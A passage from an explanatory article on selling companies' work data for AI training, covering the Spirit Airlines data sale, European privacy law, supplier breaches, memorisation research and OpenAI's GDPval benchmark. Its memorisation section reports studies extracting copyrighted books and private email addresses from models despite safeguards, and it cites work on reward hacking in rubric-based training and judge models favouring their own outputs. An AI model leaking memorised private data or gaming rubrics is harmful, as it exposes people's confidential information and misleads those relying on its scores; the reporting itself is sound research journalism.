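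According to *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), Google replied that it had "no interest" in personal information and wouldn't receive any. Spirit was bankrupt and needed to raise money for its creditors. The union's filing accepted that it could raise money from data, and the union wasn't trying to stop the sale. Some of the flight attendants were still waiting for holiday and sick pay, so they had a claim on Spirit's money as well as a stake in what happened to its emails.

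The objection pushed the final hearing back from 19 August to 9 September, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*, and the dispute continued into November. On 1 October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the law professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the union. Two of EPIC's lawyers, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), wrote in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that messages could reveal an illness, a family problem or an effort to organise colleagues against management. Someone could also combine the messages with public information to work out who had written them.

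Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji also argued that employees couldn't enforce a promise in a contract between Spirit and Google, and that most US privacy laws don't cover workers. They warned that approving the sale would encourage employers to collect more information about staff in case they could sell it later. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports that experts considered the legal questions new.

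The union and its allies won substantial changes, and Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions also withdrew their objections. The terms changed as follows:

| Issue | August agreement | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | Pay, tax, training and recruitment records included | Medical records, drug and alcohol tests, performance reviews, payroll, discipline, grievances and identity documents excluded |
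| Checking the de-identification | By a firm acceptable to Google, to Google's reasonable satisfaction | Stricter process, with an independent assessor chosen in collaboration with the union |
| Identifying people | Google promises not to do so intentionally | Google may not try to identify people or profile employees |
| Emails, Teams messages and code | Included | Most remain included |

The November column combines accounts from Vasile's *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (2026), Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026). The new terms address part of Constantin's criticism, because Google no longer decides alone whether the de-identification is good enough. They are also stronger than a private promise, because the union asked the judge to write them into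 the court's order. But a worker whose emails Google identified would still have to find out that it had happened before asking a court to act.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November 2026. He found that the procedures for de-identifying the data complied with the applicable data-protection laws, Smalley reports. As of 18 November, the written order had not appeared and nobody had confirmed the transfer, according to EconoTimes. The union had made its withdrawal conditional on the order closely matching the version it filed.

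Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that employees remain at risk whenever someone copies, licenses or steals the data. Bhatnagar sells privacy products, but the concern is reasonable because the August agreement allowed Google to pass the data to any number of other companies that accepted the same restrictions.

Spirit's business partners had less protection than its staff. US bankruptcy law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman, and the one in this case recommended approval after examining the risks to customers. Her review didn't cover employees or third parties, according to EconoTimes. Employees had unions to object for them, but a company that had negotiated a confidential price with Spirit had to notice the sale and object for itself. The original deadline for objections was only three days after the auction. Contract drafts in the archive could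 contain the kind of secret that the packaging supplier would want to protect.

Google's confidence in de-identification also seems inconsistent with its position elsewhere. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell noted that Google was resisting orders to share search data with rivals by arguing that true anonymisation is almost impossible, PPC Land reports. When Google offered to share such data in Europe, the European Commission found that Google's process had removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique search queries. Google might answer that it can protect data it keeps better than data it gives to competitors. Even so, stricter cleaning makes the data less useful, and a buyer paying $10 million wants useful data.

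### European law

European trade-secret law would treat the packaging memo much as US law does. It protects commercially valuable secrets that their holder has taken reasonable steps to guard, and a company can be liable if it knew or should have known that it received one unlawfully. Privacy law differs more. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including an employee's work emails, so it protects the warehouse supervisor's complaint, though not the food company's prices as such.

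An employer needs a legal basis for each use of that complaint. The employer may have had a good reason to store the email while managing deliveries, but selling it for AI training is a new purpose and needs its own justification. The supervisor's consent might not be enough, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. Bankruptcy doesn't remove these duties. Constantin writes in an article on SpaceX's interest in failed startups that, in Europe, a failed company can't sell data it never had a right to use in that way.

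Truly anonymous information falls outside the Regulation, so sellers have a strong reason to claim that their data is anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, set out new criteria that make this claim harder to defend. PPC Land reports that under these criteria, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link records about that person, or infer something specific about them. A memo that mentions "the supervisor at our only warehouse" fails even without a name. An archive that keeps each employee's messages linked would also have difficulty passing.

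Buyers can cite a September 2025 ruling in their favour, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. The data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The organisation that collected the data must still tell those people who the recipients will be. A European seller would therefore have to inform its employees before the sale, whereas Spirit's unions learned of the plan from bankruptcy filings.

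### Breaches at data suppliers

Whoever removes the names has to hold the original files while doing so. In the Spirit sale, that is the de-identification firm. In other deals, it may be a data supplier that serves several developers, and a theft from that supplier could expose all of them.

Mercor confirmed a security breach at the end of March 2026. Attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies use to connect their software to AI models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. WIRED reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Mercor still competed in the Spirit auction less than five months later. If it had won, Spirit would have uploaded its de-identified files to Mercor's own website.

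Suppliers can also expose data without being hacked. Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large data supplier, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included confidential material about its work for Meta, Google and xAI. People with legitimate access can leak files too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real ChatGPT prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The prompts came from chats rather than work files, but people reviewing uploaded memos would have similar opportunities to leak them.

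Redacting names before upload clearly helps against theft, because a thief can't steal names the supplier never received. Redaction gives less protection to the tasks. A supplier that writes private test tasks may store the requests, reference files and rubrics together, and anyone who steals them has both the questions and the marking scheme.

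## Can a trained model repeat the documents it learned from?

A model trained on the packaging memo may later repeat parts of it word for word to someone who never saw the file. Researchers have recovered nearly whole books from a few models, but most models repeat only a small share of their training text. The risk for a work file depends largely on how often it appears in training and on whether the developer uses it as text to imitate or only to grade the model's attempts.

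### How a model stores text

One pass of imitation training on a memo makes each word only slightly more probable given the words before it. If the model is trained on the same memo many times, the changes add up until the memo's next word is by far the most probable at almost every step. Given the right opening words, the model can then reproduce the text, even though it holds no copy that anyone could open like a file.

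The probability that a model repeats a passage exactly is the product of its probabilities at each step:

P(passage | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one token, a word or word fragment, given everything before it. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 per cent, it will repeat the passage only about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, the figure is about 60 per cent. To repeat a long passage reliably, a model therefore has to give every token a probability close to 100 per cent, which rarely happens if it hasn't memorised the passage.

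*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given k tokens that come right before the string somewhere in the training data, reproduces the string exactly when it picks the most probable token at each step. This test can miss stored text if the context is too short. In the paper's largest model, 33 per cent of the test passages were extractable with 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent with 450.

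### What makes memorisation likelier

Carlini and colleagues tested models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of text. They deliberately sampled many passages that appeared repeatedly in it. In that sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that could be extracted by 19 percentage points, and the share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. To check whether a model could complete the passages without having seen them, they gave the same passages to a similar-sized model trained on other text. It completed 6 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for the model that had seen them. Using a random sample, they found that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text.

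Those models are tiny by current standards, and repeated text may differ from other text in ways that also make it easy to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem by choosing at random which passages and biographies to insert in the training data and how many times, from zero to 256. Models memorised text inserted the same number of times less well when the rest of the training text was five times larger. A model that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model that saw them throughout.

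The evidence on unusual strings is less clear. Carlini and colleagues found that the passages memorised by models of every size were often code or heavily copied text such as software licences. A random account number may be harder to learn than an ordinary sentence, but a model that produces one has almost certainly memorised it, because it can't be guessed the way a stock phrase like "please find attached" can.

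A model can also store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small models on random tokens, which have no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached that limit, then relied increasingly on patterns that many passages share. Once the training set was large enough and free of duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

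### Books recovered from open and commercial models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. They counted a 50-token passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of repeating it exactly. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training ended, and the only passages they could extract were copyright notices and popular quotations.

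The same Llama model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the collection that contained those novels. A low average therefore gives the owner of a particular document little assurance, and the food company would need to test its own memo.

Commercial models come with safeguards against this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four such models in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. Most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

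Famous novels are close to the worst case because people quote and copy them all over the internet. An internal memo normally has no copies there.

### From books to work files

The emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, are a closer comparison. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out any address that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5 per cent of them. After reinforcement learning on factual questions that were unrelated to Enron and contained no email addresses, it produced 37 per cent. In the run that tracked invented addresses, the model produced none, so it wasn't simply guessing more freely.

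DeepSeek-V3.1 refused as often after this training as before. A developer who tests for leaks and then trains the model further may therefore rely on a result that no longer holds. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in commercial models. After further training to expand plot summaries into full text, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books that weren't in the data for that training.

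The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the same address may appear many times in a model's training data. In contrast, the measurements above suggest that if a model is trained on one of Spirit Airlines' 100 million emails only once, early in training, nobody will extract it word for word. But office email repeats the same text. Each reply may quote the whole thread, and each draft of a contract may restate the price, so a confidential figure can appear forty times in an archive with no duplicate files.

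A few thousand expert deliverables are at greater risk because a developer is likely to use them late in training and may train on them several times. A model with 8 billion parameters also has enough capacity to store them. Three thousand memos of 1,000 words each come to 60 million bits, at a generous estimate of 20 bits per word. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, the model could hold nearly 500 times as much.

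Some developers save money by training only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage of 2 bits per adapter parameter in one model, which it treats as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about a thousand of those memos. These calculations show that there is room for the text but not how much of it a model would repeat, which none of these studies measured for professional memos.

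### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training most directly, in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They used a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters and several thousand short programs, some containing invented file paths that looked private. They trained one copy of the model to imitate the programs. They also used the programs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and trained another copy using only those scores. In the tests on whole programs, they counted a program as memorised only if a control model that hadn't seen it failed to produce it.

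| Use of the programs | Programs the model memorised | Private-looking paths it repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training for the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning doesn't fully erase what a model memorised earlier. In another experiment, a model had memorised 319 programs through imitation, and between 43 and 47 per cent of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning. A developer who has the model imitate the packaging memo first and then practise the task therefore gets only partial protection against the model repeating the memo.

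*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) explains the difference by the amount of information in a reward. A pass or fail gives the model at most one bit per attempt. A score out of 15 gives at most four, so 500 attempts at the packaging memo give at most 2,000 bits. The wording of an 800-word memo takes roughly 5,000 bits even after good compression, while specifying a whole-number percentage, such as 88, takes fewer than seven. Rewards could therefore teach the model a fact from the memo, though they are a poor way to teach its wording.

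Rubrics contain many facts. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified, items that require a specific factual statement carried 49.4 per cent of the weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write each rubric from a reference answer, with instructions to mark critical facts as essential and not to copy large blocks of text. The rubric therefore includes the expert's facts without the expert's sentences. Mentioning the 30 June deadline earns three points in the packaging rubric, so after enough rewarded attempts, a model might mention it even when the lawyer's email is missing. These studies didn't test whether confidential facts leak this way.

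The model also reads the request and the reference files every time it attempts the task. Pappu and colleagues found that a model memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of such prompts after 70 passes. But Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered some training questions word for word from an open model trained on them with reinforcement learning. They hadn't expected this, because the training rewards correct answers, not reciting the questions. In a work sample, the spreadsheet and emails take the place of the question, so hiding the finished memo from the model does not protect them.

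Some methods fall between imitation and reinforcement learning. In one, a second model reads the reference answer and guides the first model's own attempts token by token. *Leaky Students* (2026) found that an outsider could often work out which records a developer had used this way. The outsider learns that a document was in the training set, a fact that may itself be confidential, but doesn't recover the text.

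### Defences and their costs

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, takes relatively little computing. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without it, and found that it cut the memorised share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, perhaps because it missed slightly different versions. It also can't help when a developer deliberately trains on the same deliverables several times. Rewording the deliverables isn't reliable either, because Wei and colleagues could still recover personal details from models trained on paraphrased biographies.

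Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, adding or removing the packaging memo changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. Anyone studying the trained model will therefore struggle to tell whether it was trained on the memo. Developers achieve this by capping each record's influence on each update and adding random noise. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning by capping the combined influence of all attempts at a task, so extra attempts don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

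Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that private training, which adds this noise, generally needed more computing, learned more slowly and produced worse models. The guarantee also applies to each record separately, so it weakens when several records contain the same secret. If forty emails mention the same price, the ε for all of them together is 4, and the factor rises from 1.1 to about 55. A developer could treat the food company's whole archive as one record, but the noise would then have to hide everything the archive contributed, including the skill the developer paid for.

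Output filters leave the model unchanged and block answers that closely match protected text, but small differences in wording can defeat them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had essentially no chance of repeating exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of repeating with at most five small edits. A filter that blocked looser matches would catch this passage, but it would also block standard contract clauses. The operator also has to keep the confidential text, or a fingerprint of it, to compare answers against. No filter can sensibly block a confidential price as short as "4 per cent". Removing the price before training is safer, provided that someone recognises it as confidential.

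### Learning an employer's method

The food company may care less about the memo than about the method behind it. Suppose it has learned from years of experience to treat each percentage point of late deliveries as equivalent to a 0.5 per cent price rise, because late packaging leaves its production lines idle. A model trained on 300 of its memos could learn that rule and apply it for a competitor. The new memos might not share any sentences with the old ones, so neither a filter nor an extraction test would find anything.

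Barbero and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can reproduce what makes its training data useful without reproducing the wording. They had an open model generate about 930,000 examples resembling its own training data, then trained another model on them. Hardly any of the first model's output counted as copied under ordinary text matching. The second model performed about as well on most tests as one trained on the original data, though it scored 50 per cent rather than 66 per cent on a test of following instructions.

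Choosing reinforcement learning over imitation wouldn't protect the rule, since both can teach general methods. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning when it had as many examples as reinforcement learning had attempts.

To check whether a model learned the rule from the company's memos, a developer could train one copy of the model with the memos and one without, then give both new contracts on which the rule leads to an unusual recommendation. If only the copy trained with the memos makes that recommendation, it probably learned the rule from them. The food company can't run this experiment because it has neither copy.

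Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is what a model stores about particular documents, from generalisation, which is what it learns about the process that produced them. By that definition, a model that learns the late-delivery rule has generalised. The developer hoped to buy this kind of learning, but the rule may also be the trade secret that the food company most wanted to keep.

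## How does GDPval turn professional work into a score?

GDPval, an economic task evaluation that OpenAI released in September 2025, is meant to measure whether a model can do professional work. Professionals compare a model's deliverable with one that another professional produced for the same request, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. To produce this score, OpenAI had to decide which jobs to include, what counts as a task and who should judge the results.

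### From the economy to 44 occupations

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These sectors range from real estate at 13.8 per cent to information at 5.4 per cent, and together they make up about 76 per cent of GDP.

GDPval looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. It took lists of what each occupation does from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, and used GPT-4o to label every item as manual or digital. It weighted the items by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if at least 60 per cent of its work counted as digital. Retail supplied four occupations and the other sectors five each, for a total of 44.

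GPT-4o interpreted "digital" broadly. Counter and rental clerks passed with 64 per cent, partly because the model labelled answering the telephone as digital, though it labelled greeting customers as manual. Registered nurses scored 81 per cent, but that doesn't mean a nurse could do four-fifths of the job at a computer. GDPval tests only the part of each occupation that produces a file, and it leaves out physical work and conversations with colleagues.

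Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. General and operations managers earn $477 billion of that and concierges $1.8 billion, but each group has 30 tasks in the full set, so an average over tasks gives both the same influence on the score. A win rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a model can do half of the economy's work, or even half of the paid work in these occupations.

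### Writing and reviewing a task

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about one in ten and paid them at least $40 an hour. Each expert first wrote a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it.

The memo about the packaging supplier could have become a task for buyers and purchasing agents, one of the manufacturing occupations. But OpenAI told contributors not to submit confidential or personal information. When reviewers found some anyway, the contributor replaced it with realistic fictional data, so the analyst's task would have been partly invented. OpenAI describes the deliverables as either actual pieces of work or similarly constructed ones.

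The results page for *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows one of the public tasks. It asks an audio technician for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request describes what each of the five musicians plays and hears, down to a loudspeaker at the drummer's ten o'clock. It also specifies how to number the loudspeakers and where to put the lists of inputs and outputs. A professional could do the job from this description without asking the band anything.

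For the 220 public tasks, the experts' median time estimate was 5 hours and their longest was 100. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each task's dollar value by multiplying its estimated time by the occupation's median hourly wage. The median value was $175, but a few long tasks raised the mean to $398. These values are estimates of labour cost, not prices that clients agreed to pay.

OpenAI's models then checked each task for possible problems, such as missing files or a job that would take only five minutes, and the expert decided what to do about any they flagged. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it from the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the expert until the task was good enough. Every task had at least three human reviews, and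 the average was five.

This process produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, which it calls the gold subset. Graders considered 89 per cent of these well specified, so the reviews seem to have produced clear instructions. The reviews probably also removed some of the confusion that makes office work difficult. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the requests.

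The public tasks cover 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, such as analysing information, but only 208 of 1,470 individual job tasks, or 14 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as covering the majority of work activities, which is accurate for the broad categories but could lead readers to overestimate how many individual tasks it covers.

### Blind comparisons

A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables. The grader marks the model's work as better than, as good as, or worse than the human's, and explains why. Graders have no fixed list of correct answers, so they can reward a memo for good judgement, a clear structure or an attractive chart.

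For the 2025 results, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so at $40 an hour the grading would cost at least $79,000 per model. This expense helps explain why OpenAI looked for a cheaper method.

Nine comparisons on the same task provide less information than comparisons on nine different tasks, because a model that is good at stage plans will tend to win all nine comparisons on the band's plan. For a model that wins or ties about 48 per cent of the time, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent. With only one comparison on each of 220 tasks, it would be about 3.4 points. The real standard error lies between these figures, and it is far larger for a single occupation with five tasks.

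The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but did not change the files' contents. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a chatbot's style might have judged its work more harshly or more favourably.

Graders often disagreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues converted each grader's verdict into a score of 1 if the model won, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it lost. They defined agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores, so the graders half agreed if one chose a win and the other a tie. Agreement averaged 71 per cent.

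Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Ignoring ties, two graders tossing coins would agree half the time. If each grader prefers a model's work in only one comparison out of eight, their verdicts will match 78 per cent of the time even if each chooses those comparisons at random. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, which is plausible, but chance would produce the same pattern.

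### The automatic grader

OpenAI also built a grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. Experts trained in writing rubrics drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the relevant occupation reviewed them. OpenAI then used a model to suggest improvements, and an expert checked every revision.

The automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. This is respectable for a tool that saves an hour of expert time per comparison. However, agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models. Other research has found that models tend to rate their own writing more highly, and a grader that does this would be a poor choice for comparing GPT-5 with its competitors.

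The grader also can't evaluate 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because they require internet access or involve programming languages it can't run. OpenAI recommends using human experts as the main graders, and its 2025 results are based on their judgments.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's models had improved from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0 per cent for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Win rates were highest on tasks that took a professional less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

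It isn't entirely clear whether the figures for OpenAI's models include ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define them as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work better, which would exclude ties. But CoinGeek reported at the time that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8 per cent of tasks. The 39.0 per cent figure is so close to this that it probably includes ties too.

Work that lost could still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review deliverables from GPT-5 that had lost. They rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, about 3 per cent of those reviewed, could do serious harm if used. In about 23 per cent of cases, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's version. They considered the rest, nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the professional's work.

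Patwardhan and colleagues revised their paper before presenting it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In the October 2025 version, they wrote that the best model matched or beat professionals in "just over half" of tasks, although the figure was 47.6 per cent. They corrected this to "just under half" in the conference version and added details about how OpenAI recruited and paid experts and how the experts wrote the rubrics.

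The description of GPT-5's particular strength also changed, from accuracy in the October version to following instructions in the conference version. The new description is hard to reconcile with a new table of errors, in which Claude Opus 4.1 does better at following instructions. Missing deliverables, missing content, missing visuals and wrong formats add up to about 8.5 per cent of Claude's work and 10.0 per cent of GPT-5's. The difference is small, and a model sorted the graders' comments into these categories, so neither description deserves much weight.

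### What OpenAI released

Patwardhan and colleagues made the 220 gold tasks public, and OpenAI kept the other 1,100 private. According to the conference paper, the released material consists of the requests and reference files, available on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't release raw deliverables that could reveal sensitive information. OpenAI can change the dataset at any time, so the files available today may differ from those the paper lists.

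A developer with the requests and files can already have a model practise the exact tasks, and the deliverables or rubrics would make that practice more effective. Owners of public tests often add a warning string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data. It fails if a developer doesn't look for it or copies the tasks without it.

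### The current ranking by Artificial Analysis

The 2025 models are now several generations old. Artificial Analysis runs newer ones on the same 220 public tasks in a version called GDPval-AA. This version measures something different from OpenAI's original test because it compares models with one another and uses other models as judges.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works in a sandbox, a computer isolated from other systems, where it can run code and search the web. It has up to 250 turns to finish a task. One of three judges then compares its files with another model's, without being told which model made which. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

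The results become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. It also adjusts for the reliability of the judges. These were the leading models at their highest settings, including releases up to November 2026:

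| Model | Developer | Elo rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1809 | ±24 |

By the formula, a reliable judge should prefer Claude Opus 5.5 to the 1600-point DeepSeek model about 82 per cent of the time, but to Muse Wonder Full only 51 per cent of the time. The margins of error of the top five models overlap, so the order among them means little.

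A panel of judges is better than the single judge Artificial Analysis used in an earlier version, because no one company's model decides every comparison. The rankings of Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are also mildly reassuring, since no judge comes from either model's developer. All three judges could still favor the same kind of document, and rotating them wouldn't correct that.

These ratings can't be used to compare a model with a professional. A previous version, released in June 2026, used human work to fix the scale, setting human performance at 1000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, objected that the human rating was unclear and that AI judges were marking AI work on public questions, as Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* describes. The current version uses a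 different reference point, so subtracting 1000 from 1866 doesn't give Claude's lead over people.

GDPval-AA counted towards Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score across several tests, until Artificial Analysis dropped it in version 5.0. It continues as a separate ranking. The index's largest office-work component is now AA-Briefcase, a private test that models take without internet access.

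### From a win rate to hours saved

OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. Those figures cover only the time and cost of running the model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a much smaller saving when a professional has to check the result.

Suppose a professional gives the task to a model, reviews its work and redoes the whole task if the work isn't good enough. The speed-up, compared with a professional working alone, is

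Speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

H is the time the professional needs to do the task, M is the time the model needs, and R is the time the professional needs to review the model's work. The win rate w is a proxy for the probability that the model's work is good enough. The professional always reviews the work, which takes R, and also does the task, which takes H, if the work isn't good enough.

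For the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional before any checking, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 0.39, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is a speedup of 1.12 (404 / 360), which saves the professional about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours.

Suppose that training on similar tasks had inflated GPT-5's win rate and the true figure was 0.30. The expected time would then be 396 minutes and the speed-up 1.02, so an inflation of nine percentage points would account for 36 of the 44 minutes saved. There is no evidence that this happened to GPT-5, which OpenAI tested before publishing the tasks, but later models could have trained on them.

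The same calculation works for money. A professional's work on a task costs $361 on average, a review costs $86, and running GPT-5 costs about 76 cents.

| True win rate | Expected time with the model | Speed-up | Cost improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 0.35 | 376 minutes | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 0.30 | 396 minutes | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 0.28 | 404 minutes | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.24 | 421 minutes | 0.96 | 1.00 |

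The estimate is so sensitive because reviewing the output takes up most of the time the model saves. The model saves time overall only if w × H is larger than M + R, which requires a win rate above 28 per cent. GPT-5's win rate was 11 points above that threshold, so a moderate error in w greatly changes the net saving. GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the professional down.

Other assumptions matter at least as much as contamination. Patwardhan and colleagues put average values into the formula. This overstates the saving if a model wins mostly on short tasks, as these models did, because a win on a short task saves less time. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, so the average is still 404. If the model wins 50 per cent of the short tasks and 28 per cent of the long ones, its average win rate is still 39 per cent, but it saves the professional only about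 11 minutes per task.

H is also uncertain. It comes from the experts' own estimates, which reviewers checked. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same tasks, which would make the speed-up 1.24 at a win rate of 0.39.

The choice of w could also make the estimate too low. A professional may only need a memo that is good enough to send, even if a colleague's would be better. If success also includes acceptable but weaker work and the cases where the second group of experts preferred the model's version, GPT-5's success rate rises to about 82 per cent and the speed-up to 2.2. The review might also take less than 109 minutes, because graders spent that time comparing the model's work with someone else's. A professional who finds one wrong figure would correct it instead of starting again.

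Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. The speed-up then approaches H × w / (M + R), or 1.39 for GPT-5. This formula holds if every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model can never do certain tasks, the professional could review attempts at them forever. But people usually improve their instructions after a bad first attempt, which would raise the chance of success.

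Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these versions includes the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. If the food company renews its packaging contract on bad advice, the loss could easily exceed the $54 that GPT-5 saves on an average task. The estimates help show which quantities matter, but the 1.12 is too fragile to use to forecast productivity.

### What the comparisons protect against

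A model that has memorised "88 per cent" gets the point on a test with an answer key. A GDPval comparison has no single answer to recall, and the grader reads the whole memo. Knowing the leaked figure helps, but the model still has to write a recommendation that a purchasing professional prefers to an experienced colleague's.

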